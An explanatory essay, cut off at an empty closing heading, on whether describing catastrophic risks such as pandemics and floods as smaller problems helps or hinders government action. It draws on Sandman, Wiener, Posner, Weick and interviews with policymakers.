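# Whether presenting catastrophic risks as smaller problems helps or hinders government response

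## Ways of presenting a catastrophic risk as a smaller problem

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do very large harm, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or an abrupt change in the climate. Some advisers and campaigners who want governments to prepare for such events present them as smaller, more familiar problems, because they expect officials to act on those more readily. Critics argue that a government will then prepare only for the smaller problem, and will trust the adviser less once it learns of the full danger. Scaling down, in the broadest sense, is any way of presenting a catastrophic risk as a smaller problem, whether candid or not.

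### The same pandemic risk in different words

Suppose a health official has to settle a budget for pandemic preparedness and hears from several advisers in one week. All of them have read *Global health 2050*, the 2024 report of the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, and all of them rely on the same results in it: tens of thousands of influenza and coronavirus pandemics that Madhav and colleagues simulated. The official hears that

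- in most years pandemics kill nobody;
- the chance of a pandemic next year with a million or more deaths is over 6%;
- the chance of one next year with 25 million or more deaths, about the toll of COVID-19, is 2–3%;
- the chance of one that large within ten years is more than one in five;
- pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average, about as many as HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria together.

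Every line accurately describes the simulations, but an official who heard only the first would probably spend very little. Probability is how likely an event is within a stated period, so it depends heavily on the period chosen. A yearly chance of 2.5% compounds to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, over ten years. Severity is how much harm the event would do if it happened.

Expected loss combines the two by multiplying the harm of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The simulations' figure of 2.5 million deaths a year was calculated this way, though hardly any real year would have a death toll close to that. Insurers set premiums by the same method. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, recommend it to policy-makers because it puts frequent small events and rare huge ones on one scale. For example, the Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016 in West Africa killed about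 11,300 people, while a severe influenza pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many but is much less likely in any given year.

The tail of a risk is the set of its least likely and most harmful outcomes. For pandemics, the tail accounts for most of the expected loss, as the advisers' numbers show. Pandemics that kill between one and 25 million people have a yearly chance of roughly 4%. Even if each killed 25 million, they would account for only about one million of the 2.5 million average deaths per year, so most of the rest must come from larger pandemics. Fan and colleagues reached the same conclusion for influenza alone. Far out in the tail of their fitted curve, a pandemic ten times as deadly is only about twenty times less likely.

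This makes the average sensitive to which events are counted. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* objects to another estimate, of 3.3 million deaths a year, because including the 1918 influenza, which struck before antibiotics existed, raises it almost tenfold. The objection is partly fair, since an average that depends so heavily on one event a century ago is a poor measurement, but leaving 1918 out amounts to assuming that nothing like it can recur. Estimates for more extreme pandemics are even less certain. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the median estimate was a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause human extinction.

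A catastrophic risk is global when the harm is worldwide, but scholars disagree about how much harm is required. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, list thresholds of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of losses), 10% of the world's population, and 25% of it. The 10% threshold is commonly used as shorthand. The Black Death meets it, but COVID-19 falls far short, as does the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.4% of humanity on the highest estimate.

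An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the part about lost potential is contested. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that, on Bostrom's fuller account, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Most officials will take the term to mean extinction, so an adviser who also means lost potential has to say so.

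### Five operations that people confuse

Understatement is giving a lower probability or severity than the speaker believes or the evidence supports. An adviser who accepts the figure of 2–3% but tells an official "about half a per cent" is misleading the official, though people can also understate in good faith when they misjudge the evidence. Sundaram and Mani contrast two figures for volcanoes in this century: the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10,000, and an estimate by Cassidy and Mani as high as 1 in 6. Part of the gap arises because Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, while Cassidy and Mani estimated the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. An official who takes the smaller number for "the risk from volcanoes" will be badly wrong, even if nobody has lied. A cautious assumption can also lead to understatement. Madhav and colleagues assumed that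 pandemic risk is not rising, but acknowledged that most experts think it is. An adviser who repeats their result as a best estimate, without that caveat, understates the risk as most experts see it.

In tail omission, the speaker makes only true statements but leaves out the worst outcomes. British emergency planning does this openly. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes the most serious risks to the country for emergency planners. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The register gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score, "catastrophic". In the previous year's register, according to a UK government policy paper, the pandemic scenario had half the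 population ill, 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 dead. The Cabinet Office assumes that 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. The deaths would amount to a little over 1% of the population, about an eighth of the share that scholars usually require for a global catastrophe.

An official who remembers only the words "worst case" may take 840,000 as the maximum. Planners can prevent this by saying that worse outcomes are possible. One influenza planning paper, since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), notes that pandemics "significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case" are possible. Tail omission is candid if the speaker declares it. Otherwise, it can mislead an official as much as a false number would, and is harder to detect.

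A stand-in is a smaller, familiar event that a speaker uses to argue for action against a larger one of the same kind. Planners can hardly avoid using stand-ins, because so few events have ever passed the thresholds for a global catastrophe. Smaller events are, in Sundaram and Mani's words, "our only guide" to who would be responsible for dealing with one. But listeners come to expect the larger event to resemble the smaller one, and sometimes it would not. *Global health 2050* puts the expected yearly losses from influenza at about twice those from coronaviruses, with deaths at much younger ages if past patterns hold. An official who learned from COVID-19 to protect older people would be poorly prepared for a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, when most of the dead were young adults and children. A speaker can use a stand-in candidly by naming the larger event and explaining how it would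 differ.

An adviser can also state the risk in full and divide the response into small tasks. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, proposed a "100 Days Mission" to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of finding a new pathogen, and the G7 governments endorsed it. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the sequencing of the virus's genome. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites modelling that puts the chance of another pandemic as devastating as COVID-19 within ten years at 27.5%, falling to 8.1% if effective vaccines are rolled out within 100 days. The official then believes that the danger is large and that one definite piece of work would cut it by more than two thirds. Such tasks are similar to what the psychologist Karl Weick called "small wins". The adviser hides nothing as long as they also mention the remaining 8.1%.

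An adviser can argue from present harms and benefits without mentioning the catastrophe. For example, the adviser might say that better disease surveillance pays for itself in ordinary outbreaks, and Sundaram and Mani agree that preparing for the largest disasters also helps with smaller, more frequent ones. The official comes to believe that the measure is worth having now, but may form no belief about the catastrophic risk. The argument is candid if the adviser thinks the present benefits justify the measure and would admit, if asked, to also being concerned about catastrophe. Many people who argue this way have no such concern. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes critical scholars of AI who stress surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias because they reject predictions of an AI apocalypse. These scholars are describing the problem at what they take to be its true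 size, so they are not evidence that campaigners find scaling down useful.

### The two claims at their strongest

The case for scaling down starts from the observation that expected loss poorly predicts how people react to danger. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman compares two hazards. One kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. The other has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some time in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but people will probably accept the first and will certainly refuse the second. Sandman calls the difference outrage, meaning how upsetting a risk is, as distinct from how much harm it is likely to do.

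Larger catastrophes alarm people more, but only up to a point. Sandman judges that a pandemic which might kill millions worries people more easily than a likelier one which would kill thousands. A pandemic that would kill billions may be the hardest to make them worry about, because they round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". Others believe the warning but freeze because they see nothing anyone could do. An adviser who describes the danger on a scale people can grasp may therefore get a measure adopted that protects against both the large event and the small one. The adviser can do this without saying anything false, by using a stand-in for the catastrophe, proposing small tasks or pointing to present benefits.

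One argument against scaling down a catastrophic risk is that if most of the expected loss lies in the worst outcomes, a government that plans for a moderate version will buy too little protection, and perhaps the wrong sort. Fan and colleagues concluded that pandemic preparation should concentrate on a severe scenario. Another argument is that scaling down damages trust. Both apply to advisers who understate the risk or leave out the worst outcomes without saying so. They have little force against an adviser who states the whole risk and then asks for the capacity to develop a vaccine within 100 days.

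Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people discussing different ways of presenting the risk. Even Sandman, whose account of disbelief supports the first side, holds that avoiding the worst case is unwise, including for a speaker who wants the audience calm. The two sides still disagree about whether the mere mention of a billion deaths makes officials stop listening, even when it comes with a workable task. If it does, the adviser would have to leave out the worst outcomes to get officials to consider the task; otherwise, the adviser can state the risk in full. Settling this requires evidence about how officials react.

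In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), David Thorstad advises people who care about existential risk to stop insisting that it is already high. This sounds similar to presenting the risk as a smaller problem, but his philosophical argument is about how much reducing the risk is worth, and he makes no claim about how ministers respond to bad news. If the danger stays high, humanity may survive one catastrophe only to fall to the next, so preventing the first is worth less.

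### What counts as a government response

A message can change some parts of a government's response without changing others. Officials may start by giving the risk their attention, such as by asking for a briefing or holding a hearing. They may then make public statements, pass laws, provide money and, finally, have agencies carry out the policy. These steps need not happen in that order, but paying attention and making speeches are easier than passing laws, funding them and carrying them out.

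In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the speech and finds that regulation against the danger was slow to develop. Whether the extinction warning succeeded therefore depends on whether success is measured by official statements or by laws. Laws can also fail to produce action. A US act of 2022 requires national disaster planning to assess and account for global catastrophic risks, but it does not guarantee funding. Sundaram and Mani report that many international rules on such hazards lack clear means of enforcement.

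Proportion to the risk is a separate test, because a government can reach the highest level of response with a programme of the wrong size. In 2016 the US government proposed to spend far more against Zika in the continental United States than it had spent there against dengue in any recent year. Sandman considers dengue the bigger hazard and attributes the difference in spending to photographs of babies harmed by Zika. Proportionate spending need not match expected deaths, since money achieves more against some dangers than others, but a well-funded plan for a mild pandemic can still fail the test.

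### Evidence of different strength

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that research on risk communication mainly concerns governments informing citizens and doctors informing patients. When an adviser briefs a minister, by contrast, the listener holds the power to act and has colleagues, a budget and an election to think about.

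Experiments on the public provide the best evidence that a message causes a change, because researchers randomly assign who hears which version. However, they usually measure opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk from AI raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about current harms. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. It does not show how such talk affects agendas, funding and regulation, which are the outcomes that matter for government response.

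Interviews with officials reach the right people and can reveal why a briefing failed to persuade them. But interviews depend on memory and candour, and an official has reasons to say the evidence was persuasive when the decision was due to pressure from the party whip. Records of what lawmakers did after a briefing (statements, bills, votes and budgets) are the strongest evidence of whether a government responded and how far the response went. They are weaker evidence of why it responded, because briefings aren't assigned to lawmakers at random, and a lawmaker who sponsors a bill after hearing an adviser may also have heard from many constituents.

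## Why governments neglect very unlikely disasters

In December 2004 a tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed around 250,000 people. A year later the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued, in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, that governments should have prepared for it. If a wave like that comes once a century, it kills 2,500 people a year on average. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons in spotting the signs (a tremor, then a sudden retreat of the sea) would have saved many of the victims, at a cost well below the average losses. Posner thought governments neglected asteroids too. NASA was spending $4 million of its annual budget of more than $10 billion on mapping large asteroids that come dangerously close to the Earth, though a good map might give years of warning.

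Advisers who present catastrophic risks as smaller problems hope to overcome this neglect, but whether they can depends on its cause. Some officials may not believe that a very unlikely disaster could happen, and a different description might persuade them. Others may believe it and still do nothing, because the disaster will probably come after they have left office or because preparing for it seems to be another department's job. Presenting the risk as a smaller problem gives these officials no new reason to act unless it also includes a benefit they would see soon.

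### "Awful" against "unlikely"

Peter Sandman's explanation is mostly about belief. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, he describes every catastrophic risk as both awful and unlikely. These features are compatible, but the first suggests taking precautions and the second suggests not worrying. People find it hard to keep both in mind while deciding which precautions make sense, so they focus on one and ignore the other or argue it away. Those who focus on how awful the event would be insist that it isn't so unlikely, while those who focus on how unlikely it is insist that it wouldn't be so bad.

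Outrage largely determines which of the two they focus on. Dangers upset people more when they are exotic, memorable or dreaded, or when somebody else controls them. Catastrophes have several of these features, so Sandman expects people to overreact to them, other things being equal. Most clients who hired him to talk about improbable disasters wanted to calm the public. The owners of one plant, for example, had neighbours who feared that a chlorine tank would explode. Sandman treats neglect as an exception that needs its own explanation.

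One reason he gives for this neglect is that people round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible", a habit he traces to research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. Until a risk gets that small, people treat it as more likely than it is. A disaster's size can also cause the rounding, because people assume that anything bigger than they have ever heard of must be extraordinarily unlikely. He therefore thinks a pandemic killing billions may worry people less than one killing millions. Most people also already picture the man who announces the end of the world as having a beard, a dirty robe and a hand-painted sign, which makes such warnings harder to take seriously.

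His contrast between millions and billions of deaths is probably the best psychological argument for using a stand-in, but he offers it as a hedged judgement from forty years of consulting and cites no experiment that compares the two pandemics. On his account, listeners dismiss the larger pandemic because they guess its probability from its size. An adviser who can show them a better estimate might therefore change their minds while still describing the full risk.

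Besides denial and a sense of futility, Sandman describes two obstacles that presenting the risk as a smaller problem would do little to remove. One is that nobody feels personally responsible for preventing a mass extinction, the way a driver feels responsible for not crashing. The other is that people may dislike the precautions more than the danger. When he campaigned in the 1980s for a freeze on nuclear weapons, many listeners agreed that the arms race might end in mass extinction but feared Soviet domination more. Likewise, people who would have to give up cars and air conditioning have a motive to conclude that climate change is mild. A minister who objects to the price of a measure will probably still object however an adviser describes the threat.

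### The seesaw in a briefing

Sandman's "risk communication seesaw" describes listeners who know that a disaster would be awful and that it is unlikely, but haven't reconciled the two. They tend to take whichever side the speaker neglects. If an adviser stresses how awful it would be, they reply that it is too unlikely to bother with, and if the adviser assures them that it is unlikely, they reply that it is too awful to live with. Listeners without an opinion tend to accept the speaker's emphasis, and those with a firm opinion keep it.

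For briefings, this oddly implies that an adviser who wants to alarm an ambivalent minister should stress how unlikely the disaster is, concede that it would be awful, and let the minister raise the objection. With a minister who has never thought about the subject, the adviser should talk about the harm directly. Neither method will do much to sway a minister who has already decided.

An adviser can follow this advice without understating anything, because the probability really is low. The advice also suggests that if an adviser leaves out the worst outcomes, an official who knows about them and is torn may bring them up unprompted, while one who has never heard of them will come away thinking the risk is smaller.

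The seesaw idea is hard to test because almost any reaction fits it if one decides afterwards whether the listener was ambivalent. A fair test would sort officials by their views before the briefing and then randomly assign them to hear more about the harm or more about the probability. Without such a test, an adviser who tells a minister that a pandemic is very unlikely is taking a gamble, because a minister who had no opinion will just agree.

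### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives politics a larger role. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which many people each take a little too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery, and together ruin it. Societies often learn to manage a commons because the damage builds up visibly. In his review of Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener (2005, *Book Reviews*) had already pointed out that shortages push up prices and give institutions time to respond. A large asteroid might give no such signal before it struck. Wiener therefore thinks the best argument for taking precautions against rare catastrophes is that nobody can learn from experience of them, and that mere uncertainty about the risk is a weaker argument.

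Two of Wiener's causes are psychological. The first, which he calls unavailability, is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, and they can't think of one for an event that has never happened. The second is "mass numbing", a term he takes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. Concern falls as the number of deaths becomes overwhelming, whereas in other cases it might keep rising with the number of deaths, whether proportionally, faster, or ever more slowly.

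The other causes are political. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, lists two of them. The first is that preventing a rare disaster brings no financial or political reward in the near term. The second, which he calls underdeterrence, is that the usual penalties for carelessness are weak. A bank that expects the state to rescue it has less reason to avoid ruin, and a disaster large enough to wipe out an institution leaves nobody to punish.

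Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about the very rarest catastrophes, because the public has no such event to remember. By contrast, risk experts often complain that the public is too frightened of unusual but memorable events, such as terrorist attacks. Wiener illustrates his prediction with sketched curves but gives no survey data. In his 2005 review, he also granted that research by Slovic and others complicates the idea that people disregard improbable dangers, since people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded ones.

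He proposes giving experts more power inside government. Offices that review regulations, such as the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the United States, could prompt departments to act on risks that voters ignore. Public disbelief would then matter less, and an adviser to such an office would have little reason to present a catastrophic risk as a smaller problem.

Wiener doesn't think every improbable catastrophe deserves attention, however. The lower the probability a government is willing to consider, the more scenarios it has to assess, and the number grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Some precautions may also create new dangers. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, could make the collision worse. It can therefore be rational for an official to ignore everything below some cut-off, but it is a mistake to set that cut-off by probability alone,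 without considering how much harm the event would do.

Posner and Wiener differ slightly on what people fail to grasp. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of *Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology, Posner thinks people can picture these disasters, because films have shown them many, but struggle with the probabilities, especially when there is no historical record to estimate them from. If he is right, describing the catastrophe more vividly won't help much, and advisers would do better to work on how they express the probability.

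### How bad extinction seems

Experiments on the public give some support to the idea that concern stops growing with the size of a disaster. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In one study, 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. They rated how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented at an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated funding work to reduce the risk as more important than funding areas such as education and health care. People evidently care about extinction when asked about it, but these questions didn't test whether they neglect it because they think it won't happen.

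The main studies used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second gap was treating extinction as uniquely bad, since it involves far fewer additional deaths than the first. Other participants answered a changed version of the question. The table gives the share in each version who found extinction uniquely bad.

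| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| About zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| With a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| With a very long and far better future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the changes raised the share, although the US result for sterility could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and give little thought to the future that extinction would prevent. If only immediate deaths count, the majority answer is reasonable, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second. People who work on reducing existential risk, however, consistently found extinction uniquely bad. An adviser from that field may therefore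 greatly overestimate how much the word "extinction" will influence a minister.

Most listeners, then, are only slightly more concerned by "everyone would die" than by "most people would die", and if Sandman is right, the stronger claim may make the speaker somewhat less credible. That is a reason to describe a smaller disaster. But a short reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of participants who saw extinction as a special case, so an adviser who thinks the distinction is important can explain it. The participants were judging outcomes in a questionnaire, not allocating a budget.

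### The big-problem paradox

*The Bigger the Problem the Littler* (Eskreis-Winkler, Troncoso Peres and Fishbach, 2024) found that when people learn that a problem is common, they infer that each case of it does less harm. The researchers call this the big-problem paradox and report it in 15 studies with 2,636 participants. Campaigners often quote large numbers to show that a problem is serious, and the paradox means that this can backfire.

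Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025) describes several of the experiments. More than 300 Chicago residents read about a local problem, such as a building that had violated a safety code, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely it was to cause harm. They gave the same building a lower rating after learning that inspectors had cited over 10,000 buildings in the city. About 120 people at a pharmaceutical company's conference rated the danger to a patient who failed to take medicine as prescribed, and their ratings also fell after they read that 75% of patients do this. Their knowledge of the field evidently did not prevent this effect, so officials could plausibly react the same way.

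The effect extended to what people were willing to do. Participants who read that over nine million American adults have chest pain each year felt less motivated to get urgent help for a friend who had it. In another experiment, the researchers could fund only one of two operations, and participants who learned which condition was common preferred to help the girl with the rare one.

The researchers attribute this to optimism. People who think the world is basically safe assume that somebody has already dealt with a widespread problem. In one study, participants who heard that certain chemicals are common in tap water were more likely to believe that the government had tested the water and made sure it was safe. If this explanation is right, the effect should be weaker where people expect less protection, so the researchers tested it by describing a poor neighbourhood. Chicago Booth's *The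 Big Problem Paradox* reports that the effect disappeared there, while Kellogg Insight reports only that it shrank. The studies averaged about 175 participants each. It is a little surprising that such small samples produced the effect every time, so the result needs independent replication.

These studies varied how common a problem was, and a catastrophe that has never happened isn't common, so they don't show that larger catastrophes worry people less. They are more relevant to the familiar events that advisers use as stand-ins. An official who hears that dangerous outbreaks occur every year may infer that health services know how to handle them. Sandman's list of outrage factors suggests something similar, because familiar hazards upset people less than exotic ones. A stand-in may therefore be easier to believe than the catastrophe but less alarming, so an adviser who uses one should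 explain why the usual defences would fail against the larger event.

### Short terms and crowded desks

Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also neglect disasters that are imaginable and not extremely unlikely. Before the flood of 2005, hurricanes had repeatedly shown that the levees around New Orleans were weak, and after each one politicians promised repairs that they did not complete. *Global health 2050* puts the yearly chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2–3%, which gives a government that serves for four years roughly a one in ten chance of facing one.

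In Project Syndicate, Posner attributes this neglect to politicians' "foreshortened political horizons". A disaster that comes once a century is as likely to strike this year as any other, but it has only about a 4% chance of striking within a four-year term. A politician who builds a warning system has to find the money now and will probably leave office before it is needed. The expected benefit to the country may far exceed the cost, but most of it goes to people who will vote after that politician has left office.

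He adds that officials deal with so many matters that they set a high threshold of attention and ignore risks below it. When a danger crosses borders, small countries may wait for large ones to pay, and the large ones may hold back to avoid encouraging them. A better description of the risk could get it past the attention threshold, but it would not change the length of a term or the temptation to let another country pay.

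### What officials say

Sandman and Wiener mainly describe the public, but *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people in and around government who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes each, and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were managing them and what stood in the way.

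Many interviewees were sceptical of government rather than of the risks, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

Their explanations were closer to Posner's than to Sandman's. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about whatever comes next. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. According to someone with experience of the United Nations, its officials respond to instructions from member states, to the news and to rival agencies that might win a bigger budget. Nathan and Hyams suggest that catastrophic risks are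 often neglected almost by accident, because nobody has time for them. They also point to climate policy, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still fail to act decisively.

The interviewees disagreed about what to call these risks. One said that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and sounds "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to terms policymakers already use. Another, who had left government for a campaigning organisation, also thought the plain words put officials off, but wanted to change that reaction. This interviewee hoped to be able to tell a general about working on existential risk within three to five years without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". The second interviewee may have been right that attitudes could change, since by 2023 a British deputy prime minister was talking about extinction at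 the United Nations.

Advisers can change a risk's label without understating the risk. An interviewee who worked on health security gave the example of a health ministry that asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness". The finance officials want to know what that means and what return it will bring, and there is no standard answer. The health ministry has to put its request in terms that a budget office can use, and citing a smaller death toll would not solve that problem. Several interviewees also turned quickly from threats to things they could get done. Advisers need to bring officials like these a definite proposal, whatever size of disaster they present with it.

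Work on a catastrophic risk may get funded without an elected politician's interest. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention, though the member neither understood nor cared about them. The interviewee and the aide changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the problem.

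Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that sixteen interviews cannot establish what officials in general think. They found participants through trusted contacts and then through the participants' own contacts, which probably favoured people who took the subject seriously. Officials who had rounded the risk down to zero would have been less likely to be interviewed. People also notice their institution's lack of time more readily than their own misjudgement of probabilities.

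There is some reason to think that officials misjudge very unlikely disasters. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes a particle collider that a US government laboratory started up in 2000. One risk model had put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter, which in theory could destroy the Earth, at no more than 1 in 10,000. The report that the laboratory commissioned said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Multiplied by the world's population, a 1 in 10,000 chance comes to more than 700,000 expected deaths, whereas US regulators often act against private companies over a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The figure was an upper limit from one model, which the report's authors later revised to 1 in 100,000, and the true chance may have been far lower. Even so, it is hard to see why anyone who had the possible death toll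 in mind would call such a limit comfortable. The laboratory also wanted to run its experiment, and Johnson argues that agencies are poor judges of dangers that they create themselves.

### Stretching the period

If people dismiss small yearly probabilities, an adviser can state the chance over a longer period, as one of the health official's advisers did with the ten-year figure for pandemics. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, chance of not happening in 25 years, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one. This is the same risk as 1% a year, but 22% is much harder to treat as zero. Multiplying 1% by 25 gives 25%, which is slightly too high because it counts a period with two disasters twice.

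The US Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the yearly chance of the New Orleans flood at 0.33%. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, points out that this amounts to almost 10% over thirty years, about the length of an American mortgage.

The calculation assumes that the chance stays the same and that each year is independent of the last. If a risk is growing, as most experts believe pandemic risk is, 22% is too low. If experts disagree about whether a danger exists, 22% is too high. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The chance for the first year is still 1%, but the chance over 25 years is about 20%, because there is an even chance that the danger does not exist.

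An adviser can also mislead by comparing an accurate long-term probability with a short-term cost. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, insists that the annual cost of protection be compared with annual expected losses. A minister who weighs a 22% long-term chance of disaster against one year's cost of preventing it will think the scheme is more than twenty times better value than it is. When costs and losses cover the same period, the comparison gives the same result however long that period is. The longer period is useful only for getting a listener to take the probability seriously.

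Stating the chance of a disaster over decades instead of a single year may not make the least likely disasters seem possible. A yearly chance of one in a million becomes one in 40,000 over 25 years, which most people would still call impossible. The method works best for dangers with a yearly chance between a fraction of one per cent and a few per cent, such as severe floods and pandemics.

Stating the risk over a longer period also does not change the length of a politician's term. A minister who hears "22% over 25 years" can work out that the chance before the next election is about 4%, and may conclude that there is plenty of time. The longer period makes more sense to an official deciding on something that will last that long, such as a levee or a hospital. It is impossible to say whether it would have made a difference in New Orleans. The Corps's yearly figure had appeared in print in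 2002, three years before the flood.

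## How a smaller problem can make action easier

An official who accepts that a disaster is likely enough to matter may still not know where to start. *Small Wins*, a 1984 paper by the psychologist Karl Weick, argues that campaigners call hunger, crime or pollution vast to get people to act, but that people who accept this description think less clearly about what to do. It recommends pursuing small wins instead, meaning concrete, complete results of moderate importance. Weick was not writing about rare catastrophes, but if he is right, the argument should apply especially to them, since hardly anything sounds bigger.

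### Why vast problems defeat people

Large problems are hard to act on partly because people can keep track of only so much at once. Weick describes cities that respond to crime by spending more on enforcement, which takes money from schools and job training and leads to more poverty, then more crime. Few people could work out a solution to the whole cycle. Someone who tackles one part can see all of it, learn quickly whether an idea works, and correct mistakes.

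The other part is arousal, meaning roughly how alert and tense a person is. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, as arousal rises, people perform better up to a point and then worse. They reach that point at lower arousal when the task is difficult. Weick adds, from research on stress, that highly aroused people notice less, fall back on the responses they learned first, lose the ones they learned last, and overestimate how much new situations resemble old ones. An alarmed health official facing an unknown pathogen might, for example, use the plan that worked against the previous pathogen.

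Encouragement can make it harder for people to act well. According to the theory of stress that Weick uses, people feel most strain when an issue is too serious to ignore and they can't tell whether they can handle it. If a campaigner tells them they can make a difference, those who dismiss the claim stay calm. Those who think it might be true become willing to try, but they are also unsure whether they will succeed, so their stress rises and they think less clearly.

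A small win avoids this because failure would have minor consequences, the task demands less, and people can see that they already have the skill for it. Their ability now clearly exceeds the demand, so they can think about the work.

Weick favours scaling problems down, but he thinks it is right to call a problem serious "if people know what to do" and have practised it thoroughly. Alarm can help a team that has drilled its response to an outbreak, because the team needs to notice only a few familiar signs. It hinders a committee still trying to work out what has gone wrong. Governments have had little practice with global catastrophes, so on this account they should do most of their planning calmly.

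Weick also recognised that arousal can be too low. The community organiser Saul Alinsky once persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood group to picket for the return of a medical service for infants, knowing that the authorities would grant it if anyone asked. Winning energised people who had almost given up. Low arousal may be the more common problem in government. Weick assumed that most people feel intensely about social problems most of the time, though he admitted that this was a simplification. The officials whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed described colleagues who had no time to think about catastrophes at all, and who therefore wouldn't need calming down.

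### Five lawsuits on the first day

Weick's best example from government is William Ruckelshaus, who became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s. His mandate was to clean up the whole environment. Ruckelshaus set most of it aside and found an obscure law, about 80 years old, that let him act against cities that polluted water. On the agency's first day, he announced lawsuits against five major cities. His staff had prepared the cases carefully, and progress came quickly. The agency went on to a long series of successes.

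He started with something the agency could do at once and do well, rather than with air pollution, which was the most visible kind. This showed other polluters that the agency was willing to act and competent.

Ruckelshaus's five lawsuits are a good example of a smaller task, but he did not need to describe pollution as a smaller problem. He already had an agency and a sweeping mandate, and he could choose five lawsuits because the government had decided that the whole environment needed protection. An adviser trying to start a programme may have no mandate to narrow.

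Weick's political reasons for small wins apply more easily to such an adviser. A congressional commission found in 1977 that a member of the US House of Representatives had 11 minutes for discretionary reading in an average working day of 11 hours. A member might read a compact, cheerful and uncontroversial proposal in that time. Opponents tend to overlook such proposals because they expect big effects to have big causes, and proposals scattered across many places are hard to attack all together. Those who lose also lose little, so they have less reason to fight. People can also accept a measure while disagreeing about the goal behind it. A legislator who thinks talk of a billion deaths absurd could still vote for better disease surveillance.

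Small wins also survive interruptions. Weick borrows a fable about counting a thousand sheets of paper while people keep interrupting. Someone who counts them in one sequence may have to recount as many as 999 sheets after a single interruption. If they make stacks of 100 as they go, they have to recount at most 108 items: nine stacks, which go quickly, and 99 loose sheets. A change of government is an interruption of this kind. Surviving it matters considerably when preparing for catastrophic risks, because a country may have to keep up its preparations through many elections before it needs them.

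### Weak points in the argument

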